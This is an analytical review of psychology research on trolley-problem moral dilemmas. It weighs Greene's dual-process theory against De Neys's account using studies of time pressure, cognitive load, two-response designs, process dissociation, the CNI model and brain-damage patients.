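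The delay supports the corrective model less strongly than a change of verdict would have. A defender of the model can say that people under load took the extra time they needed to finish deliberating. If so, a deadline should stop some of them from finishing.

In *Time and moral judgment*, Suter and Hertwig (2011) varied how long 67 psychology students had to think about moral dilemmas. The students read each dilemma for up to 35 seconds before the question appeared. One group then had 8 seconds to answer, while the other had to wait three minutes before answering. The researchers expected the groups to differ mainly on three harsh dilemmas, in which someone must be killed by direct force as a means of saving the rest. In one, the only way to keep an overloaded lifeboat afloat is to throw a passenger overboard.

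In these three dilemmas, students refused 52% of the sacrifices under time pressure and 31% after the three-minute wait, a medium effect by convention (r = 0.31). In a second experiment, 80 students had no fixed time limit. Those told to answer quickly and intuitively refused 50% of the sacrifices in the harsh dilemmas, compared with 32% among those told to deliberate (r = 0.24). The other seven dilemmas showed no significant difference in either experiment.

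These are the clearest results in favour of correction, but they come from three stories and fewer than 80 students per speed condition. The students also spent about 27 seconds reading before the clock started. Those under time pressure then answered in less than 3 seconds, although they had 8, so they may have done some of their thinking while reading.

The results from a further group of 34 students are harder to explain with the corrective model. These students spent three minutes on a distracting task and then answered intuitively. They refused 31% of the sacrifices in the harsh dilemmas, the same share as the students who had three minutes to deliberate. Suter and Hertwig suggest that unconscious thinking can also control a first gut response. Alternatively, the initial shock of the story may have worn off. Under either explanation, the passage of time affected the students' answers,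 possibly without effortful reasoning.

Research on cognitive load also provided some support. In 2012, Trémolière and colleagues tested 110 students on footbridge-type dilemmas, and those who had to remember a demanding pattern of dots gave fewer utilitarian answers. Białek and De Neys cite this study among the evidence that load "sometimes" has this effect.

Trémolière and Bonnefon later varied the number of lives at stake. Under cognitive load, fewer people accepted killing one person to save five, but load made no difference when the killing would save 500. Trémolière and Bonnefon's explanation was that people need little thought to accept such a good exchange. *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* (Quinlan and Cohen, 2025) discusses this work in a critique of Greene's theory.

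Other researchers draw the opposite conclusion from the same data. Because the number of lives influenced people's answers only under load or time pressure, they infer that hindering deliberation makes people more utilitarian. This is hard to reconcile with the drop in acceptance when five lives were at stake. But their observation still matters for the corrective model, because if people under load accept more sacrifices for 500 lives than for five, they must be taking the numbers into account without much working memory.

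### Larger samples

In *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making* (2016), Tinghög, Andersson and colleagues tested over 1,400 people in Sweden, Austria and the United States on four dilemmas. In the larger of two experiments, with 1,102 people, one group had to answer each dilemma within 35 seconds and the other had to wait 35 seconds before answering. The table shows the share who called the sacrifice morally right.

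| Dilemma | Time pressure | Time delay |
|---|---|---|
| Switch | 66% | 59% |
| Footbridge | 25% | 15% |
| Fumes in a hospital | 59% | 55% |
| Lifeboat | 46% | 51% |
| Average of all four | 48.6% | 45.3% |

The difference in the average was not significant. In the footbridge dilemma, the standard example of an intuition that needs correcting, people who had to hurry were clearly more willing to push. Only responses to the lifeboat dilemma tended in the direction the corrective model predicts.

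The 35 seconds had to cover reading as well as answering, so hurried readers may have misunderstood the stories and guessed. People who guess say "yes" about half the time, so guessing would move acceptance towards 50%. That could explain why acceptance of pushing rose from 15% to 25%, but not why acceptance in the switch case rose from 59% to 66%.

The 35-second limit may also have been too long to prevent deliberation. To check their method, the researchers ran a separate session in which people chose between a bowl with a 10% chance of a prize and a larger bowl with a 9% chance but more winning beans. With a 7-second limit, 34% chose the worse bowl, compared with 18% after a delay. This shows that time pressure impairs reasoning, but it is weak evidence that a 35-second limit does so when people have a longer text to read.

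In the smaller experiment, 311 Swedish students answered the dilemmas after a tiring attention task, while remembering digits, or under easier conditions. They accepted 46% of the sacrifices under load and 51% without it. This difference was not significant either, though a sample of that size could easily have missed a small effect.

Rosas and Aguilar-Pardo (2020) found the opposite effect to Suter and Hertwig's. Limiting the time to decide increased utilitarian answers in their studies, according to the course notes *Conflicting Evidence against a Dual-Process Theory of Moral Judgement*. All their dilemmas involved harming someone directly, and the four studies had 2,264 participants in total, far more than the early experiments.

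*The effect of cognitive load, ego depletion, induction and time restriction* (Rehren, 2024) combined 68 studies with 14,003 participants. Some studies tried to reduce deliberation with cognitive load, time limits or prior fatigue, for instance from lack of sleep. Others encouraged it with instructions or trick questions. Rehren expressed each result as g, the difference between the group averages divided by the standard deviation. A positive g meant that deliberation went with more utilitarian answers.

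The combined effect was g = 0.06 (95% confidence interval 0.00 to 0.12), just short of statistical significance. If half of the people who can't deliberate accept a sacrifice, an effect of 0.06 means about 52 or 53% of those who can deliberate accept it. For direct harms on which people disagree, where Greene expects the clearest effect, the effect was g = 0.05.

Even this estimate may be too high, because small studies with results against Greene's theory were conspicuously rare among the published ones, which suggests that many were never published. One standard correction for the missing studies gives g = −0.02. Another gives −0.11, a significant effect opposite to what the corrective model predicts, but Rehren warns that this method tends to overcorrect.

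Two results in Rehren's analysis give some support to the correction view. The effect was significant in studies that successfully checked whether their manipulation worked (0.11) and in studies of students (0.15). But Rehren compared the studies on many characteristics, so one or two such differences could be due to chance. And the effect was −0.09 in studies that combined several methods, such as a deadline and an instruction to think fast.

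About 81% of the variation came from real differences between results within the same study. An average near zero could therefore hide effects that run in opposite directions, as they did for the footbridge and the lifeboat. A group average can also hide changes of mind. If ten people in a hundred switch from "no" to "yes" when they think, and another ten switch from "yes" to "no", deliberation has changed twenty verdicts without changing the average.

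### Two answers from the same person

Bago and De Neys avoided this problem in the four studies of *The intuitive greater good* by asking each person twice. A trial in this two-response method runs as follows.

1. The participant gives the first answer that comes to mind, under time pressure and while remembering a pattern of dots.
2. The deadline and the memory task end.
3. The participant considers the same dilemma again for as long as they like and gives a final answer.

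Bago and De Neys wanted the first answer to be as close to pure intuition as possible, so they gave people both a memory task and a deadline. Białek and De Neys had used only a memory task, and Suter and Hertwig only a deadline. Adding the deadline to the memory task kept people from making up for the load by taking longer.

Two answers, each either utilitarian or deontological, can form four sequences. Quinlan and Cohen report approximate shares for three of them, which leaves about 5% for the fourth.

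| First answer | Final answer | Share of trials |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Utilitarian | 74% |
| Deontological | Utilitarian | 11% |
| Deontological | Deontological | 10% |
| Utilitarian | Deontological | about 5% |

The second row is the path that the corrective model describes. If people normally reached the utilitarian answer this way, most final utilitarian answers should be in that row. Out of 100 trials, 85 end in a utilitarian answer (74 + 11), and in 74 of those, or about 87% (87.5% using unrounded figures), the person had already given that answer under pressure. Only about one in eight final utilitarian answers replaced a refusal.

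People refused at first in 21 trials and changed their answer in 11 of them, which is more than half. They accepted at first in 79 trials and changed their answer in only 5, or about 6%. They therefore moved towards the utilitarian answer about twice as often as away from it. Corrections from refusal to acceptance were still uncommon overall, because people seldom began by refusing in these dilemmas.

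Participants kept their initial answer after deliberating in 84% of trials, and acceptance rose from 79% before deliberation to 85% after it. An experiment that compared a hurried group with an unhurried one would show only this six-point difference, and would need a large sample to detect it.

The proportions varied across the four studies, but Bago and De Neys report the same pattern in all of them and call deliberate correction "the exception rather than the rule".

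People don't seem to keep their first answer just to avoid looking inconsistent. If they did, their final answers would be poor evidence of what deliberation does. Bago and De Neys compared those final answers with a pretest in which people answered only once, with no hurried first answer to stick to. In the pretest, 85.4% of the answers were utilitarian, compared with 84.5% of the final answers in the main study.

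If everyone in the main study had stuck to their first answer, the final figure would have been about 79%, so the result is much closer to what free deliberation produces. But those two outcomes are only about six points apart. With 100 people in each group giving one answer each, the margin of error on the difference would be about ten points. Several answers per person would narrow it, but a modest reluctance to switch could still go unnoticed. The totals could also match because people in both camps stuck to their first answers and cancelled each other out.

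### Was the first answer intuitive?

Even with a deadline added, the dot task can't rule out all deliberation. Someone whose first answer accepts the sacrifice may have felt "don't do it" and overruled that feeling within a few seconds, before pressing the key. The two-response method records nothing before the first answer.

For this objection to save the corrective model, people must have completed the correction under pressure in most of the 74 trials that began and ended with a utilitarian answer. Correction would then be fast and easy, but the model was supposed to explain why the utilitarian answer is slow and effortful. Koop's mouse-tracking experiments also covered the period before the first answer, and found no general swing from "no" to "yes". The remaining disagreement is partly the earlier dispute over how little working memory a thought must use to count as an intuition.

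Quinlan and Cohen raise a different difficulty, which applies to most research on these dilemmas. Researchers read a person's way of thinking off the answer, as if each way of thinking always led to the same choice and nobody ever made a mistake. Under time pressure, people surely do make mistakes. Suppose everyone has a settled view from the start, 85% of them in favour of the sacrifice, but a sixth of all first answers are blind guesses. Half of those guesses would be "yes", so first-round acceptance would be

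5/6 × 85% + 1/6 × 50% ≈ 79%

which is the figure in the study. The small rise from the first answer to the second might therefore reflect fewer slips instead of better arguments. This possibility makes the case for correction weaker still, because some of the 11 apparent corrections would only be people repairing a wrong key press. It does less damage to the claim that utilitarian answers can come quickly, since pure guessing would have produced 50% acceptance, not 79%.

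### Dilemmas that most people accept

The high rate of acceptance is a more serious limitation. When 79% of first answers are utilitarian, most final utilitarian answers will almost inevitably have been utilitarian from the start, so the 87.5% figure partly reflects the dilemmas used.

If only 25 of 100 people gave the utilitarian answer at first in a harsher dilemma, and people changed their minds at the same rates as before, about 39 of the other 75 would switch to it and 23 of the 25 would keep it. Only 23 of the 62 final utilitarian answers, or 37%, would have been there from the start, so people would usually reach the utilitarian answer by correcting their first response.

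However, the rates probably don't carry over. In this example, deliberation raises acceptance from 25% to 62%. In the footbridge dilemma, Tinghög and colleagues also found 25% acceptance under time pressure, but only 15% among people who had to wait. Those were different people in a different design, but the figures don't suggest a large number of corrections.

Suter and Hertwig's harsh dilemmas provide the most favourable evidence for the corrective model, because acceptance there rose from 48% under time pressure to 69% after three minutes. But if hardly anyone moved from "yes" to "no", about 48 of every 69 utilitarian answers, or 70%, were already available within eight seconds, so most utilitarian answers may not have needed correction.

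In Bago and De Neys's fourth study, with 101 people, half of the dilemmas involved direct personal harm, according to Rehren's list. The share of changed answers seems to depend on how evenly a dilemma divides people. Zheng, Wang and Tian (2025), in *Does Cognitive Load Influence Moral Judgments?*, describe earlier work with dilemmas in which the victim is a member of the participant's own family. Participants changed their first answer more often in these dilemmas than in others, and about half of them accepted the sacrifice. De Neys's model predicts more frequent changes when the competing intuitions are nearly equal in strength.

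### When thinking leads people to refuse

If both answers can come to mind intuitively, deliberation should sometimes turn acceptance into refusal. *Fickle Judgments in Moral Dilemmas* (Hashimoto, Maeda and Matsumura, 2022) reports this shift in the ordinary switch case. The researchers gave 119 female students in Japan five seconds to say whether they should pull the lever, then asked them again without a time limit. They had predicted that support would rise, but it fell from 63 students (52.9%) to 52 (43.7%), and then to 44 (37.0%) after a discussion in small groups.

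They think the students became less willing to take responsibility for a death. Those who agreed more strongly with statements such as "I do not want to be responsible for victimizing one person" were less likely to pull the lever, while agreement with statements about rights and dignity had no consistent effect. So even a refusal after careful thought may have little to do with deontology.

However, the drop may reflect the questionnaire more than the extra time to think. Between their first and second answers, the students responded to ten statements about the dilemma, seven of which gave reasons against pulling the lever. Students who had not thought of the victim's dignity or their own regret had now read about both.

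Zheng and colleagues varied responsibility. In one version of their dilemmas, participants decided whether to pull the lever themselves. In the other, a friend was about to pull it and participants decided whether to stop him, so the utilitarian choice was to do nothing. Half of the 102 students had to remember a difficult dot pattern, and the other half an easy one.

When students had to act themselves, those under high load chose the sacrifice 71% of the time and those under low load 57%. When they only had to let the friend act, the figures were 70% under high load and 75% under low load, which did not differ significantly. Zheng and colleagues propose that people who are free to think consider the blame they would bear for acting, and that load interferes with this.

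This result is tentative. The difference in the first version was only moderately significant (p = 0.035). Białek and De Neys used the same four scenarios, also asked people what they would do, and used a very similar memory task, yet in their first study load made people accept fewer sacrifices. In a second experiment by Zheng and colleagues, with family members as victims, load increased acceptance whether or not the participants had to act. The researchers attribute this to the praise that people in China can expect for putting the group first, which replaces the concern about blame. Even if they are right, their original explanation covers only some of their data.

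Vega, Mata, Ferreira and Vaz (2021) found the same inconsistency within a single paper. They asked people for the first answer that came to mind and also had people consider the dilemma carefully. Quick answers were more often deontological in their first study but, as *Conflicting Evidence against a Dual-Process Theory of Moral Judgement* points out, more often utilitarian in their second, which was partly an attempt to repeat the first. The first study used only dilemmas about direct personal harm, while such dilemmas made up half of the second, which may explain the reversal. The samples were also small, with 30 people in the first study's comparison of two answers from the same person and 119 in the second study. Vega and colleagues also relied on instructions, without the deadline and memory task that Bago and De Neys used to limit early deliberation.

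What people think about seems to matter at least as much as how long they think. PsyPost's *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* describes three experiments, with 165, 249 and 503 participants, in which some people thought about their reasons before judging and others relied on their intuitions. Those who thought about their reasons were consistently more sensitive to moral norms. People told to deliberate may think of the rule against killing as well as the number of lives at stake, and deliberating doesn't itself determine which they find more convincing.

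Greene gave up the idea of a head start because of findings like those of Bago and De Neys. In *Dual-process moral judgment beyond fast and slow* (2023), he still argues for two distinct processes, based mainly on studies of people with brain damage.

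## Whether the two answers come from different mental processes

To test Greene's claim that the two answers come from different processes, researchers need to know what led to each answer. The yes or no alone doesn't show this, since indifference to the man on the footbridge can lead to the same answer as concern for the five. In *The Process Dissociation of Moral Judgments*, Conway calls it an error to equate judgments with processes, because in theory both processes contribute to every judgment.

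### Concern for lives and aversion to harm

*Deontological and utilitarian inclinations in moral decision making* (Conway and Gawronski, 2013) adapts process dissociation, a method from memory research. The method compares people's answers to conflict dilemmas with their answers to no-conflict dilemmas, and treats each answer as the result of three steps.

1. With probability U, the consequences decide the answer. The person then accepts the harm in a conflict dilemma and refuses it in a no-conflict dilemma.
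2. If the consequences don't decide it, aversion to harm does so with probability D. The person then refuses in both kinds of dilemma.
3. If neither decides it, the person accepts the harm in both.

People therefore refuse with probability U + (1 − U)D in no-conflict dilemmas and (1 − U)D in conflict dilemmas. Solving for U and D gives

U = P(no | no-conflict) − P(no | conflict)

D = P(no | conflict) / (1 − U)

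The order of the steps is a convention of the calculation. It doesn't imply that people think of the consequences first.

Suppose people refuse the harm in 88.4% of no-conflict dilemmas and 20% of conflict dilemmas. Then U = 0.884 − 0.20 = 0.684, and D = 0.20 / 0.316 ≈ 0.63. When the consequences don't decide their answer, these people refuse nearly two times out of three. Yet they hardly seem to mind causing harm if we look only at the conflict dilemmas, where they accept four out of five sacrifices.

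The method can also distinguish people who give equally many utilitarian answers. Suppose Ann and Ben each accept half of the sacrifices in conflict dilemmas. Ann refuses every harm in the no-conflict dilemmas, which gives her a U of 0.5 and a D of 1. Ben refuses only 60% of them, which gives him a U of 0.1 and a D of about 0.56. Ben is therefore less sensitive than Ann both to the lives saved and to the harm done.

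Conway reports that people with antisocial traits, such as psychopathy, give more utilitarian answers because their deontological inclination (D) is weaker, not because their utilitarian inclination (U) is stronger. People who consider being moral an important part of who they are score higher on both. This did not show in their verdicts, because the two inclinations favor opposite answers.

In two experiments, Conway and Gawronski found that cognitive load lowered the utilitarian score (U) without affecting the deontological score (D), and that encouraging empathy raised D without affecting U. If a single process produced both scores, it would be hard to explain why each can change without the other. This is some of the best behavioural evidence for Greene's distinction.

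The load result may instead come from guessing. Suppose load makes the people in the illustration guess on a fifth of the dilemmas. Their refusals then fall from 88.4% to about 81% in no-conflict dilemmas and rise from 20% to 26% in conflict dilemmas. U drops from 0.68 to 0.55, but D drops only from 0.63 to 0.57. If D had started at 0.5, guessing would not have changed it. A memory task that only made people careless could therefore seem to weaken only their concern for consequences. However, guessing can't explain why empathy raised D without affecting U.

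### Norms and the preference for doing nothing

Process dissociation also cannot separate reluctance to cause harm from a general preference for inaction, because the harmful option in all its dilemmas is an action. *Consequences, norms, and generalized inaction in moral dilemmas* (Gawronski, Armstrong and colleagues, 2017) therefore introduced the CNI model, which estimates sensitivity to consequences (C), sensitivity to moral norms (N) and a general preference for inaction (I).

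Gawronski and Ng (2024) explain the difference with a reversed footbridge case in *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research with the model. A man is about to fall in front of the trolley, which would kill him and save the five, but you could grab his arm. Someone who follows norms about harm and care would refuse to push him in the original case and would grab his arm in this one. Someone who prefers not to act would neither push him nor grab his arm.

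Each story in this research has four versions. In one story, you are the director of a hospital where a student has caught a contagious virus. In two versions, you decide whether to give her a drug that will stop the virus from spreading but kill her. In the other two, she will die unless you take her out of quarantine and send her home, which could spread the virus. In each pair, the virus kills children and old people in one version and only causes stomach cramps in the other.

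| Proposed action | Virus | Consequences favour | Norm favours | Probability of acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give the fatal drug | Deadly | Acting | Not acting | C + a |
| Give the fatal drug | Mild | Not acting | Not acting | a |
| Send the student home | Mild | Acting | Acting | C + (1 − C)N + a |
| Send the student home | Deadly | Not acting | Acting | (1 − C)N + a |

The model assumes that people base their choice on the consequences with probability C. If they don't, they follow the norm with probability N. If they do neither, they choose inaction with probability I and otherwise act. In the last column, a = (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I) is the probability that someone acts regardless of the consequences and the norm.

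Process dissociation uses dilemmas like the two versions with the fatal drug, and its equations give U = C and D = N + (1 − N)I for them. D therefore rises when people care more about norms, but also when they become more reluctant to act.

This mixture can hide differences. In the studies that Gawronski and Ng review, people were less sensitive to norms and more reluctant to act when asked what they would do than when asked what was acceptable. These two differences would tend to cancel out in D.

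The model also helps explain why the classic trolley cases produce different verdicts. In data from 702 Polish participants, sensitivity to consequences predicted answers to the switch case better than answers to footbridge, while sensitivity to norms predicted answers to footbridge better. A preference for inaction predicted refusals only in footbridge, possibly because researchers can't measure it very reliably. When people retook the test a month later, their scores for sensitivity to consequences and norms were fairly stable (correlations of 0.81 and 0.84), but their scores for inaction were not (0.41).

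### Another reading of cognitive load

When people under cognitive load accept fewer sacrifices, the load may be keeping them from weighing the consequences, or it may be making them less willing to act at all. In two experiments with 194 people each, Gawronski and colleagues found that load strengthened the preference for inaction and had no detectable effect on sensitivity to consequences or norms.

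The example below shows why ordinary dilemmas can't distinguish between these explanations. It starts from values typical of this research (C = 0.26, N = 0.56 and I = 0.54).

| Change under load | Would give the fatal drug (deadly virus) | Would send the student home (deadly virus) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 56% |
| Less weight on consequences (C = 0.19) | 35% | 62% |
| Stronger preference for inaction (I = 0.70) | 36% | 51% |

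Caring less about consequences and being more reluctant to act both make people less willing to give the drug, by almost the same amount. But caring less about consequences makes people more willing to send the student home, whereas being more reluctant to act makes them less willing.

Trémolière's finding that students under load accepted fewer footbridge-type sacrifices may therefore reflect reluctance to act. Conway and Gawronski's 2013 result is harder to explain this way. They found that load lowered U, but if the CNI model is correct, a stronger preference for inaction raises D and does not change U. So the 2013 and 2017 papers, which share two authors, reach different conclusions about whether load makes people less sensitive to consequences.

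Research on other kinds of reflection is just as mixed. Time pressure reduced sensitivity to consequences in one German study, but telling people to think carefully had no significant effect in another. Gawronski and Ng combined such experiments with studies that compare more and less reflective people. More reflection was associated with slightly greater sensitivity to consequences (r = 0.08) and to norms (r = 0.12), and was unrelated to the preference for inaction. Each correlation accounts for less than 2% of the variation, and their margins of error overlap, so they don't show that reflection favours norms over consequences. Still, Greene's theory predicts only the link with consequences, not the one with norms.

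Some psychologists doubt that the model measures what its labels suggest. In *Consequences, norms, and inaction*, Baron and Goodwin (2021) continue a dispute with its developers about this. They object that participants often disagree with the researchers about which option the norms or the consequences favour. They also object that the model can estimate I only if some people go against both norms and consequences, for example by letting the student die when the virus is mild. Some of these answers may just come from misreading the scenario.

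Gawronski and Ng reply that C and N describe patterns in people's answers, regardless of the thinking behind them. They also report that the 2017 results held up in a reanalysis that put norms before consequences in the calculation. They accept that one of the original stories, about an abduction, did not vary norms properly, and recommend dropping it.

The reply defends the model but limits what the model can show about mental processes. A high N means that someone tends to oppose actions that directly cause harm and support actions that directly prevent it. They may do so because of a feeling, a rule or a long argument. To find out whether reasoning can produce this pattern, researchers have to change how people think while making the judgment.

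### Thinking about reasons

*Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms* (Ng, Luke and Gawronski, 2023) reports three experiments, which PsyPost covered in January 2025. Participants judged 48 dilemmas, consisting of 12 stories in four versions each. Those who thought about reasons for their answers, instead of relying on their gut reactions, knew they would have to explain their reasoning at the end.

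| Experiment | Norms (N): intuition | Norms (N): reasons | Consequences (C): intuition | Consequences (C): reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| All three combined | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.26 |

Thinking about reasons raised sensitivity to norms in every experiment. It also raised sensitivity to consequences in the second experiment, but not in the others or in the combined data.

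Another group in the third experiment took a moment to think about their intuitions. Their sensitivity to norms was 0.59, no higher than in the group that answered intuitively. All three groups took about 22 minutes on average, so the extra sensitivity to norms came from what people thought about, not from how long they spent on the task.

An ordinary trolley study would have missed this effect. In the combined data, people accepted 41% of the sacrifices that broke a norm for a better outcome if they had not thought about reasons and 39% if they had, which was not a significant difference. The effect becomes clear only when the other three versions of each story are included.

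The results count against the idea that deontological answers come only from automatic emotion and that reasoning serves to override them. But the effect is small, and it became much smaller when Ng and colleagues left out five stories with possible flaws or calculated the scores differently.

It is also unclear what the participants were reasoning about. Only the reasons group expected to have to explain their answers, and people tend to think better of someone who respects moral norms. This group may have chosen answers that would be easy to defend to other people, as Ng and colleagues acknowledge. An experiment could test this by asking people to think of reasons that nobody else will see.

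The timing of reasons may matter too. In earlier work cited by Ng and colleagues, Stanley and others asked people to evaluate reasons after they had decided. People rarely changed their minds, even when the reasons went against their decision. This resembles the two-response experiments, in which most people kept their first answer.

### People who are better at reasoning

Patil, Zucchelli and colleagues (2020) reach a conclusion closer to Greene's in *Reasoning Supports Utilitarian Resolutions to Moral Dilemmas Across Diverse Measures*. They compared people who differ in how well they reason and how much they enjoy it, instead of changing how people think.

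The researchers compared 1,127 people's answers to ordinary conflict dilemmas with their scores on questionnaires and logic problems, and another 109 people's answers with their scores on a test of trick questions. Reasoning was not significantly related to utilitarian answers overall, but the evidence was too weak to rule out a relationship. In a further study of 50 people, a small sample for such a comparison, brain scans showed that those who gave more utilitarian answers had a thicker right DLPFC, the region that Greene's team had linked to abstract reasoning.

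The other five studies used process dissociation. In one pair of dilemmas, participants judged whether it is acceptable to sacrifice animals in experiments that could lead to a life-saving drug, and whether it is acceptable for a cosmetic that keeps skin smooth. Across their measures, Patil and colleagues found that people who reasoned better or were more willing to reason had a higher U, while D was unrelated to reasoning.

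People may exaggerate how much they like to think, so four of these studies measured it with a game. In games of this type, button A might usually lead to a red room and button B to a blue one, but occasionally they lead to the other room. Suppose you press A, end up in the blue room by chance, and find a prize there. You could press A again because a prize followed last time, or press B because it is more likely to take you back to the blue room.

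Pressing A again is an example of model-free learning, which attaches value directly to actions that were rewarded before. Pressing B is model-based, because it relies on a mental model of which actions lead to which outcomes. People mix the two strategies, and their choices over many rounds show how much they rely on each.

These findings don't contradict those of Ng and colleagues. Good reasoners may be more sensitive to consequences even if asking people for reasons doesn't increase their sensitivity. De Neys's account could explain this, because someone who has often compared costs and benefits may now do it automatically. The correlation would then reflect years of past reasoning, and participants would need to do little reasoning during the experiment.

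Carelessness could also produce part of the correlation. Someone who clicks at random does badly on reasoning tests and has a U close to zero, but their D is near 0.5, which is not an unusual value for D. A sample that includes some careless people could therefore show a correlation between reasoning and U but not between reasoning and D.

Other research complicates the results for D. In a study that Ng and colleagues cite, Byrd and Conway (2019) found that people who did well on arithmetical trick questions had stronger utilitarian inclinations only, but people who did well on logical ones had stronger utilitarian and deontological inclinations. "Reasoning" may be too broad a term here. Patil and colleagues count consciously applying a moral rule as reasoning. Their example is a rule to do what is best for the most people, but someone could apply a rule against killing just as consciously.

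### Greene's case for two processes

In his 2023 commentary on De Neys, Greene grants that neither answer is reliably faster and that both are intuitive in a sense. He still believes in two processes, mainly because damage to different parts of the brain has opposite effects on people's verdicts.

- **Ventromedial prefrontal cortex**, on the lower inner side of the frontal lobes. Koenigs and colleagues (2007) found that patients with damage here gave far more utilitarian answers than healthy people or patients with other brain damage. The patients also sweated less in response to emotional material, which suggests weaker emotional reactions. Three other teams reported similar verdicts.
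- **Hippocampus**, which helps people remember events and imagine scenes. McCormick and colleagues (2016) found that patients with damage here gave far more deontological answers, apparently because of strong emotional reactions. A later study found much the same, though Greene also points to one that did not.
- **Basolateral amygdala**, a region involved in choosing actions for the sake of their results. Van Honk and colleagues (2022) found that damage here also led to more deontological answers.

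Evidence from brain damage is in one respect stronger than evidence from brain scans. A region can be active during a judgment without contributing to it, but if damage to the region changes the judgment, the region probably does contribute.

To explain these effects, Greene adopts a proposal by the psychologist Fiery Cushman, one of Patil's co-authors, that deontological answers are model-free and utilitarian answers are model-based. Pushing people has often led to trouble, so the act itself feels bad, whatever it would achieve this time. Hitting a switch has no such history, which would explain why people object to it less. Utilitarian answers rely on understanding that the man's body will stop the trolley, so that one person dies and five live, and on the value of those outcomes. Patients with damage to the hippocampus or the basolateral amygdala may have difficulty using such a model,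 which would leave them with the bad feeling about the act.

Emotion plays a part in both processes, because people have to care about the outcomes to prefer one of them. Greene still considers the deontological answer more intuitive in one important respect. It comes from a feeling that depends, without people realising it, on details such as the use of one's hands. People who give the utilitarian answer can state the costs and benefits it rests on, even if they needed hardly any thought to see them.

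The evidence from brain damage has a weakness that process dissociation was meant to remove. On a yes-or-no question, any change that produces more of one answer produces less of the other, so opposite effects don't require two processes. Perhaps all these patients differ from healthy people only in how strongly they react to the thought of causing harm. A weaker reaction would make them accept more sacrifices, and a stronger one would make them refuse more. The measurements Greene cites fit this simpler explanation, because they point to weak emotional reactions in the patients who accept and strong ones in those who refuse.

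Researchers could test this by also giving the patients no-conflict dilemmas. If Greene is right, damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex should mainly lower D, while damage to the hippocampus should mainly lower U. If only the reaction to harm differs, U should be similar in both groups, and D should be low in one and high in the other.

Gawronski and Ng also object that an aversion to harmful acts explains why people refuse to act, but not why they feel they ought to act to protect someone, as in the case where the student must leave quarantine to survive. Greene could reply that people also learn from experience to feel good about acts such as helping someone in danger. He would have more trouble explaining why thinking about reasons made people more sensitive to norms, since a feeling learned from past experience shouldn't depend on whether someone is looking for a justification.

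### How to tell Greene's view from De Neys's

De Neys's model depends only on how strong each intuition is, not where it comes from. Greene's theory goes further by implying that the two answers depend on different kinds of information, even when both are quick. Evidence that people give the utilitarian answer quickly, or still give it under cognitive load, therefore can't distinguish between the two accounts.

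A better test would combine the two-response method with process dissociation and the button game. Researchers would calculate U separately for people's hurried first answers and their final ones. If the utilitarian answer is model-based from the start, people who plan ahead more in the game should have a higher U in their first answers. If the difference appears only after they have had time to think, planning probably affects their deliberation and not their intuition. A link in the first answers wouldn't prove that those answers are model-based, though, since people who plan a lot may also have had more practice at weighing consequences.

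An experiment that controls the practice could avoid this problem. Suppose people play a rescue game in which the red lever always saves more lives than the green one, and they keep playing until they pull the red lever without thinking. The researchers then tell them that the levers have swapped effects, and ask for an immediate answer while the players hold a dot pattern in memory. Many players will still choose red if practice has made it a habit, but most should switch to green if even their quick answers depend on a model of what each lever does.

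Greene's theory predicts that players will switch. De Neys's model makes a clear prediction only if he specifies what becomes automatic with practice. If the choice of a particular action becomes automatic, players should keep pulling the red lever. If the principle that saving more lives is better becomes automatic, they should switch, but they would then be applying the principle to a model of what the levers do, which is close to what Greene means by a model-based judgment.

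## Whether the deliberated answer is the better one

Even if the players in the rescue game switch levers, as Greene expects, and the utilitarian answer does depend on a mental model of each act's consequences, it doesn't follow that pushing the man is right. People can reach right or wrong answers through either careful thought or habit. Judging an answer by how people reached it also requires a claim about when each kind of thinking deserves trust.

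De Neys (2020), in *Morality, Normativity, and the Good System 2 Fallacy*, warns against an inference that makes this step too easily:

1. System 2 thinking gives correct answers.
2. Utilitarian judgments come from System 2 thinking.
3. Therefore, utilitarian judgments are correct.

He thinks the belief that System 2 is always right comes from the puzzles psychologists used when they developed the theory. Researchers designed problems such as the bat and ball so that the first answer to come to mind is wrong, and people who think longer are more likely to get them right. The psychologists who developed the theory never claimed that thinking longer always helps.

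De Neys gives an example in which deliberation does worse. Sian Beilock and Marci DeCaro asked people whether sums such as (32 − 8) / 4 leave a remainder. People could work through the steps, or notice that all the numbers are even and guess that there is no remainder. On problems where that guess was right, people with lower scores on tests of cognitive capacity did better than people with higher scores, who more often did the full calculation and risked making a mistake. The guess is wrong for (32 − 6) / 4, since dividing 26 by 4 leaves a remainder of 2, so which method is better depends on the problem.

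De Neys also denies that utilitarian judgments need System 2, citing the two-response experiments. Both premises of the inference are therefore false as general claims. But Greene argues more carefully than this, and agrees that nobody can deduce a moral conclusion from the emotional origin of a judgment.

### The argument from personal force

Greene (2010), in *Notes on “The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience” by Selim Berker*, a work in progress, starts from the trap-door experiment, in which approval rose from 31% to 59% when a switch replaced the push. In two further versions, 33% approved when the bystander pushed the man with a pole, and 63% approved when the switch was away from the footbridge. Pushing therefore affected approval, while touch and distance made little difference.

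Greene and his colleagues tested whether people judged the footbridge case differently because they doubted that pushing would work. They asked participants what they thought would really happen. Accounting for the answers reduced the difference in judgments between the ordinary switch and footbridge cases by only about 10%.

Greene then adds the premise that killing the man by pushing him is morally no different from killing him by using a switch. It follows that people's judgments about trolley cases respond to something irrelevant and are to that extent unreliable.

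The notes reply to *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience*, a critique by the philosopher Berker (2009). He argues that attempts to draw moral conclusions from brain research either make a "shoddy inference" or depend on moral intuitions about which features matter. In the second case, he thinks the intuitions alone support the conclusions.

Greene answers with an example about juries. Studies have found that a defendant's race affects jury decisions in death penalty cases. If race ought to be irrelevant, some of these decisions are unfair. Science cannot establish that race ought to be irrelevant, but without the studies nobody would be justified in concluding that some of the decisions are unfair. This is a good defense of experiments in general but a weaker one of neuroscience, because the figures for the pole and the trap door came from questioning people, not from scanning them.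 Greene accepts that brain data matter only indirectly, as part of the evidence that the two answers come from different processes.

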